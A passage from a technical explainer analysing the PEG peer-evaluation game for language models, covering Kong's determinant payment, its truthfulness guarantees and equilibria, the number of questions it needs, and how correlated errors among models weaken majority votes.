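| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On questions 1 to 4, A and B agree on "correct" for two questions and on "incorrect" for the other two, so their determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. On questions 5 to 8, they agree on "correct" for one question and on "incorrect" for two, and only B reports "correct" on question 6, so the determinant is 1 × 2 − 0 × 1 = 2. The determinants for the other pairs are calculated the same way.

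| Pair | Determinant, questions 1–4 | Determinant, questions 5–8 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A therefore earns 8 + 4 = 12, B earns 8 and C earns 4. C earns the least even though it alone is right on all eight questions, because the payment depends on how strongly a discriminator's reports are associated with its peers' reports, and A and B made the same mistakes on questions 3 and 7. One batch does not contradict the incentive result, which concerns average payments and assumes that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth.

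A discriminator that reported "correct" on everything would earn nothing, because each of its tables would have a row of zeros. The matching payment would give two such discriminators the maximum.

A single batch can produce a negative payment, although Chen and colleagues write that the payment is always non-negative. If a pair's determinants are 2 in one group and −2 in the other, the product is −4. Their argument, that both determinants should have the same sign in expectation, supports only a non-negative average payment.

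### How the policies change

Mirror descent multiplies each probability by an exponential of its gradient and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For a discriminator, the rule is

new π_i(r | x, y) ∝ old π_i(r | x, y) exp(η ∂u_i / ∂π_i(r | x, y))

where η is the learning rate, which was 0.1 in the experiments. In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient from sampled reports.

On question 6, B wrongly labelled the answer "correct". With all the other reports fixed, B earns 8 for "correct" and would have earned 16 for "incorrect". These two payments are the gradients for the two labels. One update multiplies the odds of "correct" by exp(0.1 × (8 − 16)) = 0.45. If B's policy gave "correct" a probability of 0.7, the probability falls to 0.51, so the peers' reports have moved B towards the right label.

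They can also move a discriminator away from it. On question 3, C rightly reported "incorrect" and earned 4, but "correct" would have earned 8. If C gave "incorrect" a probability of 0.7, one update reduces that to 0.61.

Chen and colleagues' sample outputs include a similar reversal. The generator wrongly answers "tectonic movements" when asked what events produce the surface cracks on Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Two of the three discriminators initially marked this answer incorrect, but after the updates all three marked it correct. The number of correct majority votes still rose from five to six across the eight sample questions.

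The language models supply initial probabilities for each question, and the algorithm then adjusts those probabilities without changing any model's weights, which is why Chen and colleagues call PEG "training-free". In the experiments, the algorithm ran for ten iterations on each batch. The updates do not affect how the models would answer a question outside the batch.

### A generator that gains from being understood

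PEG's generator does best when the discriminators can tell from each answer which target it had, whereas the generators in a GAN and in Juneja and colleagues' game gain by fooling the discriminator. If the target of PEG's generator is "incorrect", it earns a reward only if the majority labels its answer "incorrect", so a wrong answer that passes as correct earns nothing.

The game is also not zero-sum. Suppose half the targets are "correct" and the generator always meets its target. The three honest discriminators of the running example then have a positive expected payment, and the generator's expected reward is 0.896 per question. If all three discriminators instead always report "correct", they earn nothing and the generator's expected reward falls to 0.5. All four players are worse off, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

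Even the discriminators do not compete for a fixed sum. Discriminators i and j earn the same amount from the tables they share, because exchanging i and j turns a table's rows into columns, which leaves the determinant unchanged. When n = 2, the two discriminators always receive identical payments. PEG is therefore "adversarial" only in the loose sense that some models judge the output of another.

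| | Original GAN | Consensus game | PEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who knows the truth** | The trainer knows which samples are real | Nobody; the generator knows its target | Nobody; the generator knows its target |
| **What the discriminator earns a reward for** | Telling real samples from generated ones | Guessing the generator's target | Reports associated with those of its peers |
| **What the generator earns a reward for** | Samples that pass as real | The discriminator guessing its target | A majority label that matches its target |
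| **Zero-sum** | Yes | No; both players earn the same before penalties | No |

The targets also provide the mixture of right and wrong answers that the discriminators need. If every target were "correct" and the generator always succeeded, honest discriminators with perfect signals would report "correct" every time. Only one cell in each table would then be above zero, so every determinant would be zero and the discriminators would receive no reward despite their perfect judgment. Chen and colleagues do not specify how often each target should occur.

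### The generator depends on the vote

Chen and colleagues' result that honesty is a dominant strategy covers only the discriminators. In their regret analysis, they also apply it to the generator, saying that the generator and discriminators do best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do. But the generator has no private judgment to report, and its best answer depends on how the majority will label it.

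Suppose the target is "correct" and the generator gives a true answer with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4. If the majority is right 89.6% of the time, the expected reward is 0.896 for the true answer and 0.104 for the false one. Ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1 multiply the odds of the true answer by exp(0.792) = 2.2, which raises its probability to 0.77. Even if every discriminator reports honestly, most may share a misconception about this question, so that the majority is wrong 89.6% of the time. In that case the rewards are reversed, and the same ten updates reduce the probability of the true answer from 0.6 to 0.40.

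Dishonest discriminators can have the same effect without losing any payment. If all three flip their reports, the two rows of every table swap and so do the two columns, which leaves every determinant unchanged. If only one of them then switches to honest reporting, both of its determinants with each peer change sign, but their product stays the same, so it gains nothing. When most discriminators flip their reports, the generator does best by answering "Nairobi" when the target is "correct". PEG therefore still has the false equilibrium of the consensus game, and its discriminators earn exactly as much there as they would by being honest.

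As in the consensus game, the players' starting point keeps them away from this equilibrium. Chen and colleagues restrict each policy to within a distance δ of a reference policy, such as truthful reporting, and suggest starting from a model fine-tuned to follow it. Their experiments used publicly available models without further fine-tuning, so the argument that the players will avoid the false equilibrium depends on those models already being close enough to honest reporting.

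## When truthful reporting is the best strategy

Chen and colleagues' claim that honesty is a dominant strategy for PEG's discriminators depends on the determinant payment, which Kong designed for people answering multiple-choice questions. It is a form of multi-task peer prediction, in which each agent judges several similar questions and the designer compares reports across questions as well as on the same question. The matching payment, which gives two discriminators 1 each when their reports match, lacks the comparison across questions and illustrates why it is needed.

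### Why paying for agreement fails

In the running example, half of the answers are correct and each signal is right 80% of the time. Honest reporting by both discriminators is an equilibrium under the matching payment, although both would earn more if they always reported "correct". If the generator improves, honest reporting may stop being an equilibrium.

Suppose 90% of the answers are correct. A signal is then "correct" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while two signals still agree 68% of the time. If its peer is honest, a discriminator's expected payoff is 0.68 if it reports honestly and 0.74 if it always reports "correct".

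The loss comes from the "incorrect" signals. A discriminator's signal is "incorrect" with probability 0.26, and the probability that it is "incorrect" while the peer's is "correct" is 0.16. So when a discriminator judges an answer to be wrong, there is a 0.16/0.26 = 62% chance that its peer judges it to be right, and reporting "correct" is more likely to produce a match. In this example, this happens whenever more than 80% of the answers are correct, so the payment discourages discriminators from reporting mistakes when mistakes are rare. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) makes the general point that paying only for agreement discourages valuable feedback from people in the minority.

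### Subtracting agreement across questions

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a correction for cases where online workers can submit reports without doing the task. Workers checking images for objectionable content, for example, could mark every image as clean without looking. Two workers who do this always agree, whether their reports are on the same image or on different ones, while honest workers agree more often when their reports are on the same image.

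In the simplest version, discriminators A and B both judge question 1, A also judges question 2, and B also judges question 3. A earns 1 if the two reports on question 1 match, and loses 1 if A's report on question 2 matches B's report on question 3. In the running example, two honest discriminators match on the same question with probability 0.68 and on different questions with probability 0.50, so A's expected payment is 0.18. If both always report "correct", A gains 1 and loses 1, for a payment of 0. The table gives A's expected payment for each combination of strategies.

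| | Peer honest | Peer flipped | Peer always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| **Flipped** | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| **Always "correct"** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula for the honest payment gives 0.09 here instead of 0.18, because their derivation loses a factor of 2. The error does not affect the incentives.)

The correction also works when 90% of the answers are correct. Always reporting "correct" then matches an honest peer 74% of the time, whether on the same question or on different ones, so it earns nothing. Honest reporting earns 0.68 − (0.74² + 0.26²), or about 0.065, and is an equilibrium again.

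Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest reporting with full effort is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff. Agents may differ in accuracy, as long as each one that makes an effort is right at least half the time.

However, honesty is still not a dominant strategy. If the peer flips its reports, an honest discriminator loses 0.18 on average and could gain 0.18 by flipping too. The reason lies in the table of joint report probabilities. Write r₁₁ for the probability that both reports are "correct", r₀₀ for the probability that both are "incorrect", and r₁₀ and r₀₁ for the two kinds of disagreement. Since the four probabilities sum to one, the determinant can be rewritten:

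r₁₁r₀₀ − r₁₀r₀₁ = r₁₁ − (r₁₁ + r₁₀)(r₁₁ + r₀₁)

The right-hand side is the probability that both report "correct", minus what that probability would be if the reports were independent. The corresponding difference for "incorrect" has the same value, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's expected payment is twice the determinant. In the running example, the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If one discriminator flips its reports, the determinant becomes −0.09 and the expected payment becomes negative. Kong's payment is proportional to the square of the determinant, which is positive in both cases.

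### Grades of truthfulness

The weakest guarantee is a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is a best response to honest peers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls a scheme informed-truthful if, in addition, no equilibrium has a higher payoff than the honest one and every uninformed strategy has a strictly lower payoff. Under Kong's dominant truthfulness, defined earlier, honesty is a best response whatever strategies the peers use.

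| Payment | Truthful equilibrium | Informed truthfulness | Dominant truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat fee** | Yes, trivially | No | No |
| **Matching** | Only if neither label is too common | No | No |
| **Dasgupta and Ghosh** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Determinant** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shnayder and colleagues describe Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme as strongly truthful, meaning that the honest equilibrium has a strictly higher payoff than any other. Two flipped discriminators must be an exception, since they also get 0.18 each.

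Kong points out that a scheme can be dominantly truthful without being informed-truthful. Suppose two discriminators judge four questions and receive the determinant payment, and each also receives a bonus of 1 if its peer reports "correct" on all four. A discriminator cannot affect its own bonus, so honesty remains dominant. But two honest discriminators would each expect a bonus of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, while two that always report "correct" would each receive 1 and earn more overall. The determinant payment on its own avoids this problem because uninformative reports earn nothing.

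### The determinant payment

As in PEG, the designer splits the batch into two groups, here with at least two questions each. For each pair of discriminators, the designer counts their joint reports in one 2 × 2 table per group. A discriminator earns the product of the two tables' determinants, summed over its peers.

The smallest possible batch has two groups of two questions. Suppose A and B both report "correct" on question 1 and "incorrect" on question 2. Their first table has a 1 in each agreement cell, so its determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. On question 3, A reports "correct" and B reports "incorrect", and on question 4 they swap answers. The second determinant is 0 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so the payment is −1.

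With two questions in a group, the determinant can only be 1, −1 or 0. It is 0 if either discriminator gave both questions the same label. Otherwise, each discriminator used both labels, and the determinant is 1 if they agreed on both questions and −1 if they disagreed on both.

The designer does not need to estimate how common each signal is or how accurate the discriminators are. Kong calls such a scheme "detail-free". However, each group must contain more than one question. Chen and colleagues write that the division into groups is arbitrary and require only four questions in total, but if one group had a single question, its determinant would always be zero and nobody would earn anything.

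### Proof for two labels

Let a be the probability that discriminator i reports "incorrect" when its signal is "correct", and b the probability that it reports "correct" when its signal is "incorrect". Define

d_i = 1 − a − b

An honest discriminator has d_i = 1, and a flipped one has d_i = −1. An uninformative one has d_i = 0, because it reports "correct" with the same probability for both signals, which means 1 − a = b. All other strategies have d_i between −1 and 1.

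**The joint reports.** If the signal s is 1 or 0, the discriminator reports 1 with probability b + d_i s. Let U be the table of joint signal probabilities and R the table of joint report probabilities. As shown above, the determinant of R is the probability that both reports are 1 minus the product of the separate probabilities. Writing E for an average over questions, this is:

det(R) = E[(b_i + d_i s_i)(b_j + d_j s_j)] − (b_i + d_i E[s_i])(b_j + d_j E[s_j])

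Multiplying out, every term containing b_i or b_j cancels, which leaves:

det(R) = d_i d_j (E[s_i s_j] − E[s_i]E[s_j]) = d_i d_j det(U)

Misreporting therefore shrinks the determinant by the factor d_i, and flipping changes its sign.

In a group of two questions, the determinant of the counts is 1 with probability 2r₁₁r₀₀ and −1 with probability 2r₁₀r₀₁, with the factor of 2 because either question can come first. The expected determinant is therefore 2 det(R). Each pair of questions in a larger group contributes the same amount, so a group of m questions has an expected determinant of m(m − 1) det(R).

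**The product.** The two groups contain different questions, so their determinants are independent and the expected product is the product of the expectations. With m₁ and m₂ questions in the groups, the expected payment from peer j is:

m₁(m₁ − 1) m₂(m₂ − 1) × d_i² d_j² det(U)²

Discriminator i controls only d_i. Since d_i² is at most 1, honesty maximises the payment from every peer, whatever the peers' values of d_j. The only other strategy with d_i² = 1 is the flipped one. If det(U) is not zero and at least one peer's reports depend on its signal, every strategy except these two earns strictly less than honesty.

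The argument assumes that the questions are independent and share the same table U, that each discriminator uses one strategy for the whole batch, and that the discriminators do not coordinate their random choices. Chen and colleagues also assume that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth. The proof does not use that assumption, but it affects whether the payment rewards accuracy.

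Kong's proof for any number of labels has the same structure. A strategy is a table of probabilities whose rows sum to one, and the table of joint reports is the product of the two strategies and U. The determinant of the joint table is therefore the product of their three determinants, and a strategy's determinant is at most 1 in absolute value.

### Four questions worked through

In the running example, det(U) = 0.09, so with four questions an honest discriminator with one honest peer has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.09² = 0.0324. The table shows the payoffs of other strategies with the same peer.

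| Strategy | d_i | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 1 | 0.0324 |
| **Changes three in ten "incorrect" signals to "correct"** | 0.7 | 0.0159 |
| **Misreports either signal 20% of the time** | 0.6 | 0.0117 |
| **Always "correct"** | 0 | 0 |
| **Flipped** | −1 | 0.0324 |

A discriminator that misreports 20% of the signals loses 64% of its payment. Its truthful peer loses the same amount, because the two always receive equal payments from the tables they share. If both misreport 20% of the time, each has an expected payment of only 0.0042.

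The payment for a single batch varies widely around these averages. For two honest discriminators, each group's determinant is 1 with probability 2 × 0.34² = 0.2312 and −1 with probability 2 × 0.16² = 0.0512. The payment is therefore 1 in 5.6% of batches, −1 in 2.4% and 0 in the rest. It can be negative even when everyone is honest, although the expected payment is proportional to a square and so is never negative. The standard deviation is about 0.28, nearly nine times the mean. A designer would have to average about 300 batches to reduce the standard error to half the mean.

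With larger batches, fewer batches are needed for the same relative precision. For eight questions in two equal groups, as in the previous section's example batch, the expected payment from each honest peer is 144 × 0.0081 = 1.17 and the standard deviation is 3.8, so about 42 batches would be enough.

The designer can also reduce the noise without asking more questions. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* notes that Kong's payment can change if the same questions come in a different order, since the order determines the groups. The paper gives a version that does not depend on the order and proves it has the lowest variance of any payment with the same expectation and number of questions. With four questions, this version is the average of Kong's payment over the three ways of dividing them into pairs. In the running example, it is 2/3 in 8.4% of batches, −1/3 in 7.1% and 0 in the rest.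 The mean is still 0.0324, but the standard deviation falls to 0.21.

Discriminators with better signals earn more on average. Suppose one of three honest discriminators is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The expected payment is 0.115 for the more accurate one and 0.090 for each of the others. Kong proves more generally that, with at least three informative agents whose errors are independent given the truth, the difference between two agents' expected payments is proportional to the difference in their quality. Quality here is the squared determinant of the table that pairs an agent's reports with the true answers. Payments can therefore be used to rank discriminators without an answer key. But a flipped discriminator has the same squared determinant as an honest one, so this ranking rates a discriminator that is wrong 90% of the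 time as highly as one that is right 90% of the time.

### The other equilibria

The formula for the expected payment makes it possible to find every equilibrium, if we keep the assumption of one strategy per batch and if every pair's signals have a non-zero determinant. With four questions and the same table U for every pair, discriminator i expects:

4 det(U)² × d_i² × (the sum of d_j² over all peers)

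If any peer is informative, the sum is positive, and i's best choices are d_i = 1 and d_i = −1. If all of the peers are uninformative, the sum is zero and i earns nothing whatever it does. There are therefore two kinds of equilibrium:

- **Informative:** each discriminator is either completely honest or completely flipped. With n discriminators, there are 2ⁿ such combinations, all with the same expected payments.
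- **Uninformative:** every discriminator reports in a way that does not depend on its signal, and all of them earn nothing.

No equilibrium combines the two, because an uninformative discriminator with an informative peer would gain by becoming honest or flipped.

With three discriminators there are eight informative equilibria. They have very different effects on the majority vote, which determines the generator's reward.

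| Discriminators | Majority is right | Expected payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| **Three honest** | 89.6% | 0.0648 |
| **Two honest, one flipped** | 70.4% | 0.0648 |
| **One honest, two flipped** | 29.6% | 0.0648 |
| **Three flipped** | 10.4% | 0.0648 |
| **All always "correct"** | 50% | 0 |

With one flipped discriminator, the majority is right if both honest ones are right (0.64), or if only one of them is right and the flipped one also reports the right label (0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064). The total is 70.4%, lower than the 80% accuracy of a single honest discriminator. With two flipped discriminators, the majority is wrong more often than a coin toss, even though the payments are the same as before.

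Chen and colleagues acknowledge the tie in their appendix, writing that deviating lowers the payment unless the deviation is a permutation of the truth. With two labels, the only permutation other than honesty is the flip. Their main text omits this exception, and their convergence theorem refers to "the unique Nash equilibrium" of PEG, but the full game has more than one equilibrium. The honest equilibrium can be unique only if the discriminators' policies are constrained to stay close enough to honesty to exclude both flipping and uninformative play.

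### What could select the honest equilibrium

One possibility is to start near honesty. Since the payment is proportional to d_i², a discriminator with an informative peer gains by moving d_i towards 1 if it is positive and towards −1 if it is negative. To get from honesty to flipping in small steps, the discriminator would have to pass through d_i = 0, where its payment is zero. A discriminator that misreports 20% of its signals has d_i = 0.6, which is well above zero. This argument gives only the direction in which the payment increases, and a learning rule may not follow that direction.

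Another possibility is to include a peer that is certain to be honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh state that if each task has any chance of including a trusted agent who is honest and right more than half the time, full effort and honesty are "essentially the only equilibrium" of their scheme. Even a small chance rules out blind reporting, because if a peer is honest with probability q and otherwise always reports "correct", an honest report earns 0.18q in the running example and a blind report earns nothing.

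A discriminator may still have reason to flip its reports. If its peer is honest with probability q and otherwise flipped, honesty earns 0.18(2q − 1), which is positive only if q is more than one half. Under the determinant payment, even a peer that is certainly honest gives the discriminator no reason to prefer honesty, because honest and flipped reports both earn 0.0324.

A few known answers are more effective, because the designer needs them only to tell which of two groups of discriminators is honest. The designer can find the groups without any known answers. If the signals of honest discriminators are positively correlated, the average determinant for a pair is positive when both are honest or both are flipped, and negative when only one is flipped. With enough batches, the designer can use these signs to sort the discriminators into the two groups.

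To find out, the designer can reverse one camp's reports, so that all three discriminators are on the same side, and compare the majority vote with some known answers. The vote should be right either 89.6% or 10.4% of the time. Keeping the votes if they match most of three known answers, and reversing them otherwise, would identify the right side with probability 97%. With five known answers, the probability would be 99%.

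The designer can also break the tie in the payments by hiding a few questions with known answers in each batch and adding a small reward for labelling them correctly. In the running example, an honest discriminator earns the reward 80% of the time, a flipped one 20% and an uninformative one 50%. Honesty is then the only strategy that maximises both parts of the payment, which eliminates both the flipped and uninformative equilibria. Dasgupta and Ghosh reject known answers as the main incentive because checking enough of them would be very wasteful. Breaking a tie takes far fewer, but the scheme is no longer completely label-free.

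### Strategies that depend on the whole batch

The proof assumed that a discriminator applies one strategy to each question separately. But one that receives the whole batch at once could choose its reports together, for example by never marking every answer incorrect. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, examines how far Kong's guarantees still hold in that case.

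Honesty is still a best response if the peers use the same strategy for every question. The proof for four questions is by cases within each group of two. If a discriminator gives both questions the same label, the determinant is zero. If it gives them different labels although its signals are the same, the determinant is as likely to be 1 as −1, so the expectation is zero. In the remaining case, both the labels and the signals differ. In the running example, an honest peer reports "correct" with probability 0.68 when the discriminator's own signal is "correct" and 0.32 when it is "incorrect". The expected determinant is then 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 if the discriminator reports its two signals truthfully, and −0.36 if it swaps them.

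The payment multiplies the two groups' determinants, so the discriminator does best by reporting honestly in both groups or swapping in both. Either choice gives an expected payment of 0.36² = 0.1296 when the signals differ in both groups. This happens in a quarter of batches, so the average is again 0.0324. In the other three quarters, the expected payment is zero whatever the discriminator reports. Honesty is therefore never worse than any other reporting strategy, but it is no better in most four-question batches.

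The guarantee disappears if the peers can also use joint strategies. Suppose two discriminators ignore their signals and report "correct", "incorrect", "correct", "incorrect" on the four questions. Each group's determinant is 1, so each discriminator earns 1 every time. Two honest discriminators earn 0.0324 in the running example, and even with perfect signals they would earn only 0.25. Frongillo concludes that both dominant and informed truthfulness fail here. If one discriminator follows the pattern, the other earns 1 by following it too, but an expected 0 by reporting honestly.

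Following the pattern is also an equilibrium, since no one can earn more than 1 from one peer with four questions. It requires coordination, which Kong's scheme is meant to prevent by giving agents the questions in independent random orders and not letting them communicate. Random ordering does not prevent a pattern based on the content of the questions. In PEG, each discriminator has a separate policy for each question, so the learning rule can change the discriminator's reports on one question without changing them on another. The assumption of one strategy per batch therefore does not follow from PEG's design.

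### How many questions the payment needs

For C labels, each group's table is C × C. If a group has fewer than C questions, at least one label is missing from a discriminator's reports, so the table has a row of zeros and its determinant is zero. Each group therefore needs at least C questions, and the two groups together need at least 2C. Kong shows that 2C questions are enough.

Squaring the determinant from one group would take fewer questions, but it would reward noise, because the average of a square is not the square of the average. Two discriminators that toss coins on two questions have a determinant of 1 or −1 a quarter of the time, so squaring would give them an average payment of 0.25. Two honest discriminators in the running example would earn only 0.28. Multiplying determinants from separate groups removes this reward for noise, because the coin-tossers' products are −1 as often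 as 1 and so average to zero.

No other payment works with fewer questions under the same conditions. For two labels, *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* proves that with three or fewer questions, any suitable payment has an expected value of zero for every pair of agents. With four or five questions, the expected payment must be a multiple of the squared determinant. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the minimum to any number of labels. If both agents have n labels, 2n questions are necessary and sufficient.

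These results require three conditions:

- The designer fixes the payment rule without knowing the joint distribution of signals, and the rule must work for every distribution.
- Independent reports have an expected payment of zero.
- No agent can gain by misreporting, if it applies the same strategy to each question.

The case of two labels shows why the minimum is four questions. The probability of any set of reports on K questions is a product of K cells of the table R. The expected payment is a weighted sum of these products, so it is a polynomial of degree at most K in the cells. It must be zero whenever det(R) = 0, because two-label reports are independent exactly when the determinant is zero. It also cannot be negative, or an agent would gain by reporting at random. Since det(R) can be positive or negative, the polynomial must reach zero at det(R) = 0 without changing sign, as x² does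 at x = 0. It must therefore contain det(R)² as a factor. The determinant has degree two, so its square has degree four, and K must be at least four.

With more than two labels, reports can be dependent even when the determinant is zero, so the proof takes more work. Kong's 2026 paper first shows that the expected payment must be zero whenever one label never occurs, and then whenever one row of the table is a combination of the others with non-negative weights. The same argument about not changing sign then gives the squared determinant. Kong reports that GPT-5.5 helped substantially with this part of the proof. A formal version in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, covers the main theorems.

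The theorem has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to let discriminators express doubt. One of Kong's examples is a table of three labels with these joint probabilities, to which we can attach the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "unsure":

| | Peer "correct" | Peer "incorrect" | Peer "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Correct"** | 3/18 | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| **"Incorrect"** | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |
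| **"Unsure"** | 2/18 | 2/18 | 2/18 |

The discriminators' signals are related, since "correct" occurs with "correct" three times as often as with "incorrect". But the last row is the average of the other two, so the determinant is zero and honest discriminators would earn nothing on average. The theorem implies that no other payment based on a fixed number of questions could reward them here without violating one of the three conditions.

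The two discriminators also need the same number of labels. If one grades answers from one to five and the other only marks them correct or incorrect, the five-label discriminator's expected payment must always be zero, however many questions they answer.

Accepting a weaker guarantee avoids these limits. Kong's 2026 paper describes a payment that needs only four questions for any number of labels. Its expected value is the sum of the squared differences between each cell and the value it would have if the reports were independent, so it is positive whenever honest reports are dependent. For the table with "unsure", this is 4/324, or about 0.012. The payment discourages relabelling, reporting without regard to the signal, and any mixture of the two. With two labels, those mixtures include every possible strategy, and the expected payment is four times the squared determinant. With three or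 more, some lies are still profitable. In one of Kong's examples, an agent with three labels raises its expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9 by reporting its third signal as if it were the first.

The minimum also holds only when the number of questions is fixed in advance. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* gives a payment that needs fewer than three questions on average, although a single batch may need many more.

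With two labels and six or more questions, there are alternatives to the squared determinant. Those in Kong's 2021 paper measure how informative a joint table is by the volume of the set of less informative tables that an agent could produce from it by misreporting. They are meant to reward effort more efficiently, and Kong writes that new payments are unnecessary if judging the questions takes no effort. Chen and colleagues assume that their discriminators judge without effort, so PEG has little reason to use these alternatives, even though its batches of eight questions are large enough for them.

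## What must be true of the discriminators

To prove that honesty is a dominant strategy in PEG, Chen and colleagues assume that the questions in a batch are similar and independent, that each discriminator uses one reporting strategy for all of them, and that the discriminators' signals are independent given the truth. They also define an informative peer. Without one, a discriminator earns no more by reporting honestly than by using any other strategy.

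Most of these conditions concern incentives. If they fail, a discriminator may gain by misreporting. Independence given the truth concerns accuracy, because honest discriminators that make the same mistakes will vote for the same wrong answers, however well the reward works.

### Similar and independent questions

Kong calls questions "a priori similar" if the discriminators' signals have the same table of joint probabilities, U, for every question. The signals on one question must also carry no information about the signals on another.

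If every discriminator keeps to one strategy, similarity is a stronger condition than the proof needs. Let D₁ and D₂ be the expected determinants of the two groups when everyone is honest. Even if the questions differ, misreporting multiplies both by the same factor, so the expected payment from peer j is:

d_i² d_j² × D₁ × D₂

As before, d_i is 1 for an honest discriminator, −1 for a flipped one and 0 for an uninformative one. Honesty is therefore still a best choice if D₁ and D₂ have the same sign.

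D₁ and D₂ can have opposite signs if a discriminator is reliable on one subject and misinformed about another. Suppose the first group has two geology questions, on which both discriminators are right 80% of the time. The second group has two chemistry questions, on which one discriminator has a misconception and is right only 20% of the time. Then D₁ = 0.18 and D₂ = −0.18, so if both discriminators report honestly, each has an expected payment of −0.0324. Either could raise its expected payment to zero by reporting "correct" on every question.

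Independence between questions matters because the payment multiplies two determinants, one from each group of questions. If the second group repeated the questions of the first, two discriminators with stable opinions would have the same determinant in both groups. The payment would then be the square of that determinant, which rewards noise almost as well as honesty, as shown earlier.

Chen and colleagues write that they enforce similarity by presenting the same subjects and problems in every round. This makes the rounds similar to each other, but the proof requires similar questions within each batch, and their eight sample questions cover topics as different as volcanoes and hydrogen peroxide.

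They also tried batches of 4 to 15 questions. Accuracy was stable on the easiest dataset and drifted slightly downwards on the other three, which they attribute to the greater variety of questions in a large batch. Another possible cause is that going from four questions to eight multiplies the expected payment by 36, so the discriminators take much larger steps at a fixed learning rate.

### An informative peer

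Two discriminators are informative peers if det(U) is not zero. If it is zero for every pair, every strategy has an expected payment of zero, so honesty is a best choice only because all strategies do equally well. The same happens if all the peers ignore their signals. No payment can rule this out because, as Shnayder and colleagues note, peer prediction always has an equilibrium in which the reports reveal nothing.

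A determinant close to zero satisfies the definition but provides very little incentive. Suppose a fraction p of the answers are correct, and two discriminators with independent errors are right with probabilities a and b. Then:

det(U) = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The table shows what this means for a batch of four questions.

| Answers that are correct | Accuracy of both discriminators | det(U) | Expected payment for honesty |
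|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.0324 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.0324 | 0.0042 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.0036 | 0.00005 |

The incentive is weakest when mediocre discriminators judge a generator that is nearly always right. PEG's "incorrect" targets strengthen the incentive in this case, as long as the generator meets them.

Chen and colleagues don't report measured determinants for their models, but their sample outputs give cause for concern. After the updates, two of the three discriminators marked all eight answers "correct". Every pair of discriminators includes at least one of those two, so every determinant is zero, however the questions are grouped. If payment were based on these labels, all three discriminators would earn nothing. The expected payment could still be nonzero if the underlying probabilities vary from question to question.

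Even a large determinant shows only that two signals have something in common, which might be the truth or a shared mistake.

### Honest discriminators with the same errors

Chen and colleagues argue that their discriminators are naturally independent given the truth, because they are separate instances that each process their own inputs. Such discriminators can't exchange messages, but they can still make the same mistakes. For example, two copies of one model, given the same prompt and no randomness, always give the same answer.

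The dominance result still holds despite this problem, because misreporting shrinks the determinant by the same factor whatever makes the signals correlated. Kong introduces true answers, and the assumption that signals are independent given those answers, only in a later part of the paper that uses payments to rank agents by quality.

The majority vote does depend on independence. If the three discriminators in the running example make identical errors instead of independent ones, the vote's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 80%. The payment, however, rises. Identical signals that take the value "correct" half the time have a determinant of 0.25, so each honest peer contributes 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 instead of 0.0324.

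Errors can be correlated even if the discriminators have nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose three discriminators are always right on half the questions, and each is right 60% of the time on the rest. Each averages 80%, and their errors are independent on any given question. But the majority is right on only 64.8% of the hard questions, or 82.4% overall.

| Errors of three discriminators that are right 80% of the time | Error correlation | Majority is right | Expected payment from one honest peer |
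|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 89.6% | 0.032 |
| Independent, but half the questions are hard | 0.25 | 82.4% | 0.068 |
| Same signal on 39% of questions, otherwise independent | 0.39 | 85.9% | 0.093 |
| Identical | 1 | 80% | 0.25 |

The correlation between pairs does not fully determine the majority's accuracy, as the two middle rows show. But in every case, the discriminators earn more and their majority vote is less accurate than if their errors were independent.

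Shared errors also distort the ranking of discriminators. Suppose two discriminators have identical signals that are right 80% of the time, and a third has independent errors and is right 90% of the time. Each of the identical two earns 0.25 from the other and 0.058 from the third, for a total of 0.308. The third earns only 0.115, although it is the most accurate. It also has no influence on the majority vote, because the other two always agree, so the vote is right 80% of the time. If all three had independent errors, the vote would be right 92.8% of the time.

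### How often language models err together

Several recent studies have measured shared errors directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choices. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, against 13%.

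Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, which the random baseline does not account for. The cause of the agreement matters little for PEG, since a tempting wrong answer violates independence just as a shared training set does.

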